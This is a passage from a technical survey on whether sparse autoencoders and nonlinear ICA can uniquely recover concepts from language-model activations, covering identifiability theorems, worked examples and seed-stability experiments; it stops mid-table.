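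2. Replace the second measurement by its rank among the data points with the same x₁, y₂ = F(x₂ | x₁). This rank is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so y₂ is independent of y₁.
3. Continue in the same way, ranking each further measurement among the data points that agree on all the earlier ones.

The resulting variables are independent, and they determine x exactly. But the first "source" is only x₁ on a new scale, no matter how thoroughly x₁ mixes the true sources.

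A false solution can look natural. Let s₁ and s₂ be the times somebody spends on two tasks, independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. We measure the total, x₁ = s₁ + s₂, and the first time, x₂ = s₁. For a given total, s₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and that total, so the construction returns the total on a new scale and the share s₁/(s₁ + s₂), which are exactly independent. If we take the measurements in the opposite order, it returns 1 − e^(−s₁) and 1 − e^(−s₂), the true sources on a new scale. Both solutions fit the data perfectly, so we cannot use the data to choose between them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that, in general, each ordering of the measurements can give a different solution.

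Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version that applies directly to machine learning. For any two or more independent sources with a density, there are infinitely many invertible transformations that leave their joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. The construction again uses a rotation. One can convert each source to a Gaussian variable by matching ranks, rotate the Gaussian variables, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and then convert them back. A method given only x can't distinguish the original sources from the transformed ones, so it can be right about at most one set. The Apollo argument about activations has the same form, with different later layers in place of different sources.

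The group also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets whose true factors were known. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the group found no evident way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of recovering the sources, because their theorem covers arbitrary generative processes and real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. This requires assumptions about the method, so that it prefers certain solutions, and about the data, so that those solutions are the right ones. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), for example, keeps the assumption that the sources are independent and adds sparsity conditions that make them identifiable.

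A sparse autoencoder's linear decoder already restricts which solutions it can find. The autoencoder could not use the total and the share as its two coefficients, because recomputing s₁ requires multiplying them. But this restriction excludes false solutions only to the extent that the linear representation hypothesis holds for the concepts in question. If the network represents a concept along a curve, a linear decoder excludes the correct solution too.

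### How variation in the data helps

Suppose we also have data on the two tasks from a second environment, where the mean of s₁ is still 1 but the mean of s₂ is 3. The true sources are still independent there, but the total and the share are not, because a large total usually means that s₂ was large and the first task's share was small. The false solution therefore fails on the new data. If both means had doubled instead, the total and the share would have stayed independent, so the second environment has to change the two sources in different ways to tell the solutions apart.

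Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, based the first general identifiability proof for nonlinear ICA on this kind of variation. They divide a time series into segments and assume that the distributions of the sources change from segment to segment while the mixing function stays the same. The simplest case has Gaussian sources with mean zero whose variances σᵢ² change. Comparing the density of x in segment τ with its density in segment 1 gives

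log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = −½ Σᵢ (1/σᵢ²(τ) − 1/σᵢ²(1)) sᵢ² + constant.

The mixing function stretches or compresses the densities in both segments by the same factor, so the factor cancels when we compare them. Each comparison gives a weighted sum of the squared sources. If the weights vary independently enough between segments (the matrix of weights has full column rank), the comparisons determine the squares up to an invertible linear map. Squares are never Gaussian, so ordinary linear ICA can remove this map.

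Hyvärinen and Morioka obtain these quantities by training a network to predict which segment each data point came from. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the last hidden layer contains the squared sources up to a linear map. Training requires each data point's segment number but no labels for the sources.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, replaced the segment number with any observed auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or a time index. Their main conditions for n sources are:

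- Given u, the sources are independent, and each has a distribution from an exponential family (a broad class that includes the Gaussian) with k parameters that depend on u.
- Different values of the sources always give different noise-free measurements.
- Any noise in the measurements is independent of the sources.
- There are at least nk + 1 values of u across which the parameters vary independently, so that the matrix of their differences is invertible.

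Under these conditions, and a few technical ones, the data determine the sources up to a linear map and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each source. Mild further assumptions usually reduce the linear map to a reordering, but if only the means of Gaussian sources vary, the rotation problem remains. Two Gaussian sources whose means and variances both vary have k = 2, so they need five values of u. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, had earlier proved a related theorem that requires 2n + 1 sufficiently different values of u.

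In a simulation with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 points each, Khemakhem and colleagues' method recovered the sources with an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. Three similar methods that ignored the segments failed to recover the sources.

An auxiliary variable u also weakens the independence assumption, because the sources only have to be independent once u is known. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives an example of two sources that depend on a common variable u and have separate noise. Ordinary ICA can't recover them perfectly even from a linear mixture, because the shared cause makes them dependent, but they are independent given u. Genre might play this role for text. Legal terms and Latin phrases occur together in a mixed corpus because both are common in court opinions, but they could be nearly independent within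 court opinions and within cookery books.

Variation in the data therefore helps identify the hidden sources in a way that more text of the same kind can't. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, describes a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't separate them. The merged atom along (4, 2, 1) in the toy dictionary arose for the same reason. Researchers usually fit sparse autoencoders to texts pooled from many places and ignore where each text came from, which discards the variable that these theorems use.

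The requirement that the mixing function stay the same across environments fits language models fairly well, because the network's weights don't change when the genre of the input text does. However, the way concepts turn into words might change with genre.

The theorem's other requirements fit language models less well. It assumes that the sources can vary freely and that different source values always give different measurements, so there can't be more sources than measurements, which excludes superposition. Even without this restriction, the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues fitted, with 131,072 atoms, would need at least 131,073 suitably different environments. The original version of Khemakhem and colleagues' paper extended the result to discrete observations, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to tokens.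 The guarantees also hold only in the limit of infinite data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that neither of two main auxiliary-variable approaches comes with any guidance on how much data is enough.

### Networks with the same outputs

The theorems so far concern the hidden causes of data. A similar question about networks is whether two that give the same outputs on every text must also have the same activations.

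For a language model's last layer, there is a fairly complete answer. Let f(t) be the final activation after a text t, with M dimensions, and let w_v be the vector that the model stores for each possible next token v. The probability of v is

p(v | t) = exp(f(t) · w_v) / Σ_v′ exp(f(t) · w_v′).

The outputs don't completely determine the activations. For any invertible matrix B, a second network could have activations Bf(t) and token vectors (Bᵀ)⁻¹w_v. Its dot products, and therefore its probabilities, would be the same.

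Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under one condition this is the only freedom. Suppose a second network, with activations f′(t) and token vectors w′_v, gives the same probabilities. Take two tokens a and b. The ratio of their probabilities is equal in the two networks, and taking its logarithm removes the denominators:

(w_a − w_b) · f(t) = (w′_a − w′_b) · f′(t).

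The difference vectors for M such pairs of tokens form the columns of two matrices, L for the first network and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀf(t) = L′ᵀf′(t) for every text t. If both matrices are invertible, f′(t) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(t), so the same linear map takes the first network's activations to the second's for every text.

The condition that such pairs exist is called diversity. It requires at least M + 1 tokens whose vectors do not all lie in a smaller subspace. The smallest GPT-2 model has more than enough tokens, with about 50,000 for 768 dimensions.

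In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) remove the diversity condition and the requirement that both networks have the same number of dimensions. Without these conditions, the linear relation holds only between the parts of the activations that affect the output. For example, if the differences between token vectors span 500 of 768 dimensions, two networks with identical outputs could differ arbitrarily in the other 268. Marconato and colleagues use this result to show that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all networks with the same outputs or in none. One such property is that a linear probe on a text's activation can predict how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?"

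Real networks never have exactly equal outputs, so the practical value of these theorems depends on what happens when outputs are nearly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal outputs guarantee very little about whether representations are similar. In their construction, all token vectors have the same length ρ, and each activation is closest in direction to the vector of the token the model predicts. A second network has the same token vectors in a different order, with its clusters of activations rearranged to match. Both networks predict the same token for every input and differ only in how they distribute the remaining probability. As ρ grows, that remaining probability and the difference between the outputs shrink towards zero, but the activations stay where they were.

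Simulated pairs of networks show the effect. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two output distributions differ. The canonical correlation is 1 if a linear map relates the two sets of activations and 0 if they have no linear relation.

| Length ρ of the token vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
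| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained two image classifiers with two-dimensional activations on the same data. In one network the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other it lay between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were almost identical, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their activations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the construction because the networks' outputs were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. It shows only that equally good networks can represent their data differently.

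Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance based on log probabilities, which takes into account differences in the probabilities that two networks give to very unlikely tokens. If the networks are within ε of each other, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity. With 768 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/1,536.

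There is some evidence that real networks are more alike than the theorems require. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the final activations were much more strongly correlated across models than those from three earlier layers. In their image experiments, linear similarity increased with the amount of data and the size of the network. Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar representations in a small synthetic task. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers regularly see parallel directions, such as from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest", where equal outputs alone would not guarantee them. They suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may narrow the possibilities further.

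All these theorems concern the last layer, where a single known formula maps activations to outputs. Researchers often fit dictionaries to middle layers, where identifiability is still an open problem, according to Nielsen and colleagues.

### What a linear map does to a dictionary

Suppose that two networks do have linearly related activations, x′ = Bx, and that a dictionary D describes the first network exactly, so that x = Dz. Then

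x′ = B(Dz) = (BD)z.

The matrix BD is a dictionary for the second network with exactly the same codes. If an atom is active on 12 tokens of a document in one network, its counterpart is active on the same 12 tokens in the other. The two networks therefore share exact sparse codes. They also share independent sources, because BA is another mixing matrix.

Applying B can change the atoms' angles and lengths. Suppose two atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and B divides the second coordinate by four. The atoms become (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.2), whose cosine similarity is about 0.95. A researcher who compared angles would think the concepts were loosely related in one network and almost the same in the other, although both networks' outputs were identical.

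This also affects the fitting of dictionaries, because the usual objective depends on lengths. Consider the activation (2, 2) and two ways to write it as a sum of two atoms:

- It equals (2, 0) + (0, 2). With atoms of length one, the coefficients are 2 and 2, which add up to 4.
- It equals (3, 1) + (−1, 1). The coefficients are √10 and √2, which add up to about 4.58.

The sparsity penalty is lower for the first pair. If B shrinks the first coordinate to a tenth of its value, the activation becomes (0.2, 2). The first pair becomes (0.2, 0) + (0, 2), with coefficients that add up to 2.2. The second becomes (0.3, 1) + (−0.1, 1), with coefficients that add up to about 2.05. The penalty is now lower for the second pair. A sparse autoencoder could therefore learn different atoms from two networks that give the same output for every input. The reconstruction error also depends on B, because B changes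 how much an error in each direction counts.

### Features that come from the network's training data

If two networks are flexible enough to match the distribution of their training text exactly, they have the same outputs, and by the linear identifiability theorem their final activations are linearly related, given enough diversity. Any exact sparse code for one network is then also a code for the other. The distribution of the training text therefore determines this structure, regardless of the seed or the details of the weights.

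A feature of this kind belongs to the network, because the network's output depends on it. It also reflects the training data, because any other network that learned those data equally well would have it. It is not a data feature as defined earlier, since a network with random weights would not have it. An atom that reflects the data used to fit the dictionary is different, because the corpus used to fit a sparse autoencoder can be much smaller and narrower than the network's training corpus, and its regularities may not matter to the network.

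The exact match is an idealisation because, as Marconato and colleagues note, a model of this form gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, including many that never occur in real text. Still, the argument explains why Bricken and colleagues' evidence that features recur in different models is ambiguous. The models may share these features because they learned from similar text, in which case a network trained on quite different text might not have them. Roeder and colleagues warn, in discussing social bias, that a representation that reappears in every training run can look objective even though it depends on choices about the data and the task.

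### Assumptions that language models may not meet

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in ICA when the sources are concepts in text. Red and blue exclude each other in the colour-and-shape example, and base64 digits occur only in base64 text. Concepts that share a topic, style or language tend to occur together. Conditioning on an observed variable such as genre would remove some of this dependence, but a concept that is a special case of another would still depend on it within every genre.

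ICA also fixes the number of sources in advance. This is reasonable for microphones in a room, since the room contains a definite number of people. Feature splitting gives some reason to doubt that text contains a definite number of concepts. Peng and colleagues found some atoms at every dictionary size, which is more encouraging, but there could still be a long tail of other atoms whose number depends on the settings.

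The most basic assumption is that hidden sources generated the data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe a process in which a sparse vector of concepts is sampled, an unknown function turns it into a text, and the network turns the text into an activation that is approximately linear in the concepts. In their simulations this is true by construction. For real text it is a modelling choice, since people do not write by first sampling a list of numbers, and nobody has a record of the true concepts to check a dictionary against.

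Joshi and colleagues accept this and argue that an interpreter can discover only the distinctions that the available interactions reveal. For example, a magnetised iron filing can look and weigh the same as an unmagnetised one, so an observer can't tell them apart until a magnet is brought near. On this view, a dictionary is right or wrong only relative to a set of texts and interventions, which a claim of identifiability has to specify. Structural identifiability in the original sense has no clear meaning without true sources, but statistical identifiability still has one, because researchers can check whether independent fits agree without assuming that any of them is correct.

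## When a sparse dictionary is unique

While ICA assumes independent sources, dictionary learning assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few atoms contribute to each activation, and it tolerates a good deal of dependence among them. Whether sparsity is enough for uniqueness depends on two questions, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues separate. The first is whether a given activation has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known. The second is whether only one dictionary gives all the activations sparse codes when only the activations are known.

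### The code, when the dictionary is known

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Take as atoms the three columns from the earlier ICA example with two measurements:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (1, 1)/√2.

No two of them lie along the same line, but a₁ + a₂ − √2a₃ = 0, so the spark is 3.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) show in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that if an activation has a code with fewer than spark/2 active atoms, every other code for it has more active atoms. To see why, suppose z and z′ are different codes for the same activation, so D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ then combines atoms into zero, so it has at least as many non-zero entries as the spark. Each of those entries must be non-zero in z or z′, so the two codes together have at least as many active atoms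 as the spark. If z has fewer than spark/2, z′ must have more than spark/2.

Here half the spark is 1.5, so one-atom codes are unique but two-atom codes are not. For example, (1, 1) is both a₁ + a₂ and √2a₃. The sparsest code is √2a₃, which is wrong if the activation came from a₁ and a₂. For (2, 1), 2a₁ + a₂ and a₁ + √2a₃ both use two atoms, so counting atoms can't decide between them. Minimizing the usual penalty would select the second, because its coefficients add up to about 2.41 rather than 3, regardless of which code was true.

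In higher dimensions, the theorem can guarantee uniqueness for codes with more active atoms. If the atoms point in random directions in d dimensions, the spark is d + 1 with probability one, the highest possible value. In 512 dimensions, every code with up to 256 active atoms would then be unique. But a fitted dictionary may not look random, and a single pair of parallel atoms lowers the spark to 2. The theorem then guarantees uniqueness only for the zero activation. Finding the spark of a large dictionary is also impractical because it requires searching through subsets of atoms.

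Another weakness of the spark is that it ignores near misses. Two almost parallel atoms are linearly independent, but a tiny error in the activation could make one look like the other. The restricted isometry property measures how close a dictionary comes to such confusions. A dictionary has this property at order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zero entries. The difference between two codes with k active atoms each has at most 2k non-zero entries. If the property holds at order 2k with δ below 1, two such codes can't produce the same activation, and a smaller δ keeps their activations further apart. For example, let two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2, or about 1.41, apart, but the activations are only about 0.32 apart. For these atoms δ is 0.95.

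At order 2, δ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms, which Bruckstein and colleagues call the mutual coherence, μ. It is easy to compute, and a code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active atoms is guaranteed to be the sparsest one. This guarantee is weak, because a single pair of atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.5 limits it to codes with one active atom.

Random dictionaries again do much better. They satisfy the restricted isometry property with high probability if the number of dimensions is at least of the order of k ln(N/k), where N is the number of atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate the requirement for a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Leaving constant factors aside, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions, while a linear map would need about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,096, which is enough for the nonlinear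 method but far too few for a linear map.

Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, but it also becomes manageable under such conditions. When the atoms overlap little and the true code is sparse enough, the code with the fewest active atoms is the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which linear programming can find.

### The dictionary, when only the activations are known

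The easiest case has one active atom per activation. If each of the dictionary's N atoms occurs at least once, the activations lie on N lines through the origin. Any other dictionary of N atoms that explains each activation with a single atom must put one atom on each line, so it can differ from the first only in the order and scale of its atoms.

When each input has two active atoms, activations that share the same pair lie in a plane. If some inputs contain red and square and others contain red and circle, their two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for red. The data must therefore include enough activations to determine each plane, and enough different planes through each atom to determine its line.

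Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that the dictionary is unique under conditions that Hillar and Sommer (2011) list in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Every activation has exactly k active atoms, each possible set of k atoms occurs in at least k + 1 activations, and the activations have no accidental linear relations. The 2006 theorem compared the true dictionary only with other dictionaries that met similar conditions, and Hillar and Sommer removed most of those restrictions. They assume that no two codes with k active atoms produce the same activation under the true dictionary, which is equivalent to a spark above 2k. They then draw k + 1 random codes for each set of k atoms. With probability one, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all these activations with at most k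 active atoms each matches the true dictionary, and its codes match the true codes, up to order and scale.

The theorem requires sparse codes, enough samples and every combination of active atoms. The number of activations required in this version is (k + 1) times the number of ways to choose k atoms from N. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues fitted had 131,072 atoms. If only two atoms are active at a time, a dictionary of that size requires about 26 billion activations, and they used 8 billion. With 32 active atoms, the low end of the common range, it requires around 10¹³⁰.

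These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer cite computer experiments in which far less data was enough. The variety requirement is harder to relax for text, because no corpus contains every combination of 32 concepts and some concepts exclude each other. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point to a more flexible condition that requires sufficient variety but not every combination, though it is still a condition on the corpus.

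Real fits also leave some reconstruction error. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries* (2016) extends the uniqueness guarantee to noisy activations and shows that the error in the recovered dictionary and codes grows at most in proportion to the noise. This makes the classical results more relevant to practice, since a theorem that assumes exact reconstruction might have failed with even slight noise.

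The theorem compares dictionaries of equal size, so applying it requires knowing the true number of atoms. It also covers only solutions that already reproduce the data with sparse codes, and Hillar and Sommer leave open when a learning algorithm will find such a solution.

They also give a reason not to judge a dictionary by how its atoms look. In one experiment, a random matrix compressed small patches of natural images to half their dimensions, and the atoms learned from the compressed patches looked like noise. But correlating the coefficients with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that sparse coding usually finds in natural images, which showed that the codes had captured the right structure.

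### Two concepts that always occur together

Concepts must occur in varied combinations even when there are only two of them, as with the merged atom in the toy dictionary. Suppose a network represents legal language along (1, 0) and Latin along (0, 1), and the two always occur together in the proportion 3 to 4 in a corpus of court opinions. Every activation on that corpus is then a multiple of (3, 4).

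An autoencoder with two atoms and a weak sparsity penalty will look for atoms that reproduce the activations almost exactly, with the smallest possible coefficients. The best choice changes as the corpus grows:

| Fitting data | Best atoms | Sum of coefficients for (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal language and Latin together | (0.6, 0.8), with the other atom unused | 5 |
| The same, plus texts with legal language alone | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
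| The same, plus texts with Latin alone | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 7 |

The network is the same in all three rows. More court opinions of the first kind would not help, because they would only add points to the same line. Texts that separate the concepts do help, but the data must include both legal language without Latin and Latin without legal language. If Latin never occurs without legal language, training does not favor giving Latin its own atom.

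Even the result in the last row depends on dictionary size. With room for a third atom, the dictionary would again include (0.6, 0.8), because that atom lowers the sum for (3, 4) from 7 to 5. A researcher who added the right texts but also enlarged the dictionary might therefore still find the merged atom. Dorrell's optimality conditions describe this dependence on co-occurrence more generally, without assuming that a list of true concepts generated the data.

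### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

The classical theorems apply to any method that reproduces the data with sufficiently sparse codes. A sparse autoencoder has to compute its codes in one pass, and its training may not reach the best solution, so it requires separate theorems.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a uniqueness result for a simplified autoencoder with no offsets, no sparsity penalty, and an encoder that is the transpose of its decoder. In this setup, the activations are linear mixtures of true features, which are non-negative, independent and identically distributed, and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. As the probability that a feature is active approaches zero, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error. They are the only solution, up to order, if the autoencoder has exactly as many atoms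 as features.

When features are this rare, almost every nonzero activation contains just one, so the theorem comes close to the easy one-atom case. The theorem also assumes that no two features have a positive dot product, which limits a space of d dimensions to 2d features, or 1,024 in 512 dimensions. Most dictionaries that researchers fit to language models have far more features per dimension than that.

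Cui and colleagues show how recovery can fail when several features are active. For example, if three directions in the plane point 120 degrees apart and their features have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, an encoder with exactly the right directions returns 0.3, 0 and 0, because the features largely cancel in the activation. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since equal amounts of all three features add up to zero. But a search for a sparse code with the same directions would reproduce the activation exactly with 0.4, 0.2 and 0, recovering two of the three features instead of one.

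Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder and decoder to differ, and their theory also covers transcoders and crosscoders. They replace the reconstruction loss with a simpler one computed separately for each true feature. If each of N features is active with probability q ≤ 1/N, the two losses differ by at most N²q²C, where C is the largest squared reconstruction error on any input. At q = 1/N this bound equals C, which makes it barely informative. The approximation is good only when features are so rare that most inputs contain none.

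Even then, a perfect score doesn't guarantee recovery. The simplified loss is zero whenever the autoencoder correctly rebuilds each true direction presented alone. If the autoencoder has more atoms than there are features, many solutions achieve this, and some contain none of the true directions. For instance, let the true directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the autoencoder have the atoms

(1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2.

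Half the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is the feature (1, 0), and half the sum of (1, 1) and (−1, 1) is the feature (0, 1). An encoder that projects onto the three atoms and replaces negative values with zero finds these coefficients. Reconstruction is perfect, yet every atom is at least 45 degrees from both features. A sparsity term would penalize this solution for using two atoms when one would be enough, but the loss in the theorem has no such term.

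Training can also get stuck before it reaches a perfect score. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two features and only two atoms, in which one atom responds to both features and the other never responds. The first atom rebuilds each feature as (½, ½). This is a partial minimum, meaning that neither changing the decoder alone nor making a small change to the encoder alone can reduce the error. They prove that partial minima exist for a large class of patterns in which one atom responds to several features.

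They then tested several kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was active on about 1% of inputs, so about ten were active at once, which is well outside the range where the simplified loss is accurate. They counted a feature as recovered if its best match had a cosine similarity above 0.95. With 16,000 atoms, TopK autoencoders recovered 84.9% of the features. Crosscoders recovered 56.4% and transcoders 23.6%. Autoencoders with the ordinary ReLU encoder recovered none, and their best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.205.

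Tang and colleagues improved the results somewhat by fixing a few atoms to features they already knew, which raised the TopK result on the remaining features to 87.6%. To do this for a language model, a researcher would first have to find trustworthy directions in some other way.

### Good reconstruction without recovery

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a harder test of when an autoencoder recovers true features and when it merges them. It follows a protocol that the mathematician Lionel Levine proposed as an open problem. The data have 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. In some settings, a fraction of the features are nested: these "children" can be active only when their "parents" are. Without nesting, each feature is active with probability 1/32, so an activation contains eight on average.

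Plascencia trained ordinary ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty in ten settings, using 20 random starts for each. Full recovery required every feature to have its own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of the 200 fits achieved this, and none contained an atom that met the definition of a merger. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches between a feature and an atom (0.42%) reached the threshold.

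The reconstruction was nearly perfect, with an average squared error of at most about a thousandth of the activations' average squared length. But the typical feature's best match had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. This is better than the roughly 0.35 expected from 256 random atoms, but far too low to count as recovery. Plascencia calls this state the diffuse phase.

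The density of the codes helps explain how both results are possible. In the setting without nested features, an activation contained about eight true features, but the autoencoder used about 123 atoms to describe it. Across all ten settings, the learned codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Hillar and Sommer's theorem does not apply to these solutions, because it compares only dictionaries whose codes are as sparse as the true ones. Random atoms in 64 dimensions have a spark of 65, so any code of up to 32 active atoms would have been unique with the true dictionary. Each activation therefore contained enough information to identify its features given the true atoms, but training did not find those atoms.

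More training made little difference. Plascencia doubled the number of updates in the most promising setting, and the median best match rose from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 fits with a faster and more common training method, covering all 165 settings in the protocol, also produced no full recovery and no mergers, though a third of these fits had only 128 atoms, too few to recover 256 features. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 atoms helped most in the original test, but it raised the share of matched features only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

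The absence of mergers is surprising given the theory. For two nested features, the best dictionary under exact sparse coding contains the parent and a merged atom, as in the second row of the table. The trained autoencoders learned neither this dictionary nor the one a researcher would have wanted. Plascencia does not conclude that they missed the best solution to their own objective, because that objective includes an encoder and 256 features, and nobody knows its optimum.

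Other sparse autoencoders may not fail like this. The experiment used one random set of directions and the oldest kind of encoder, without common remedies such as restarting unused atoms. It also had four features per dimension, compared with only about 1.3 in Tang and colleagues' test. TopK encoders rule out very dense codes by construction, which may be why they did much better in that test. But the researcher has to choose a suitable k without knowing how many features are active.

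Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that, in their artificial data, a step-by-step search for the code worked almost perfectly with the true dictionary. Replacing an autoencoder's encoder with the same search did not close the gap, because many of the atoms in the learned dictionary pointed in the wrong directions.

If a fit did meet every condition and recover the true atoms, we would know which directions the process that generated the activations combined, and in what amounts. The Apollo argument would still apply, because the theorems' assumptions don't involve the later layers, g. In the last row of the table, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the correct atoms even if the output of the later layers doesn't depend on Latin.

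## Whether repeated training finds the same dictionary

Researchers test whether a dictionary is statistically identifiable by fitting it again with a new random seed and checking whether they get the same atoms. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical identifiability as being consistent and structural identifiability as being consistently "correct".

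Their definitions include an error tolerance, because independent runs never agree exactly. If every run is within ε of the true variables once its atoms are put in the right order, then any two runs are within 2ε of each other. But runs that agree this closely may still be far from the true variables.

### Pairing the atoms of two dictionaries

Two fits list their atoms in different orders, so a comparison has to start by pairing them. The usual method is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. For example, let one dictionary have atoms at 0 and 30 degrees in the plane, and let the other have atoms at 20 and 90 degrees. The similarities are:

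| | Atom at 20° | Atom at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Atom at 0° | 0.94 | 0 |
| Atom at 30° | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The best one-to-one pairing matches 0° with 20° and 30° with 90°, for a total cosine similarity of 1.44. At the commonly used threshold of 0.7, the dictionaries share one atom out of two. If each atom were instead matched to its nearest neighbour, the atoms at 0° and 30° would both match the one at 20°, and both would count as shared. The choice of rule seems to matter little for real dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two rules selected almost the same atoms, with an overlap of 98%.

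A threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within 0.04 of zero. But two directions that meet it can still be about 45 degrees apart.

Each atom also has two directions, its column in the decoder and its row in the encoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match the two sets of directions separately and call an atom shared only if both matchings choose the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of atoms that pass this test alongside two looser measures, the average similarity to the nearest neighbour and the fraction of atoms whose nearest neighbour exceeds 0.7. These measures can differ widely. If every atom's nearest neighbour had a similarity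 of 0.69, the average would be 0.69 but the shared fraction would be zero.

Comparing codes from two dictionaries requires renumbering the atoms of one to match the other. The score for each activation is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either. Two codes with 40 active atoms each, 20 of them in common, score 20/60, or 0.33.

### How many atoms come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 atoms, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the starting values. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their atoms. Dictionaries of 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study, shared 30%.

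After seven more runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched atoms were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The atom assigned to it in another run responded to fragments of words, and the alignment between the two was only 0.10. A single run therefore misses interpretable atoms that another run would have found.

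These figures are more likely to be too high than too low. In most seed experiments, all runs see the data in the same order, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) points out that this probably makes their atoms easier to match. Shared starting values can also make atoms easier to match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the autoencoders in its public Gemma 2 collection started from one seed, which may partly explain why another group could match atoms between neighbouring layers. Archetypal SAEs, a variant that ties atoms to the data, have also been reported to be stable, and *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes this to shared starting values.

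### ReLU, TopK and the case for consistency

Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell when they added atoms or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty than for TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the same difference on GPT-2. For each atom they estimated how often a similar one appears in an independent run, using 96 runs in their main experiment. They call an atom stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Some of their results for dictionaries of 16,384 atoms were:

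| Encoder | Active atoms per token | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
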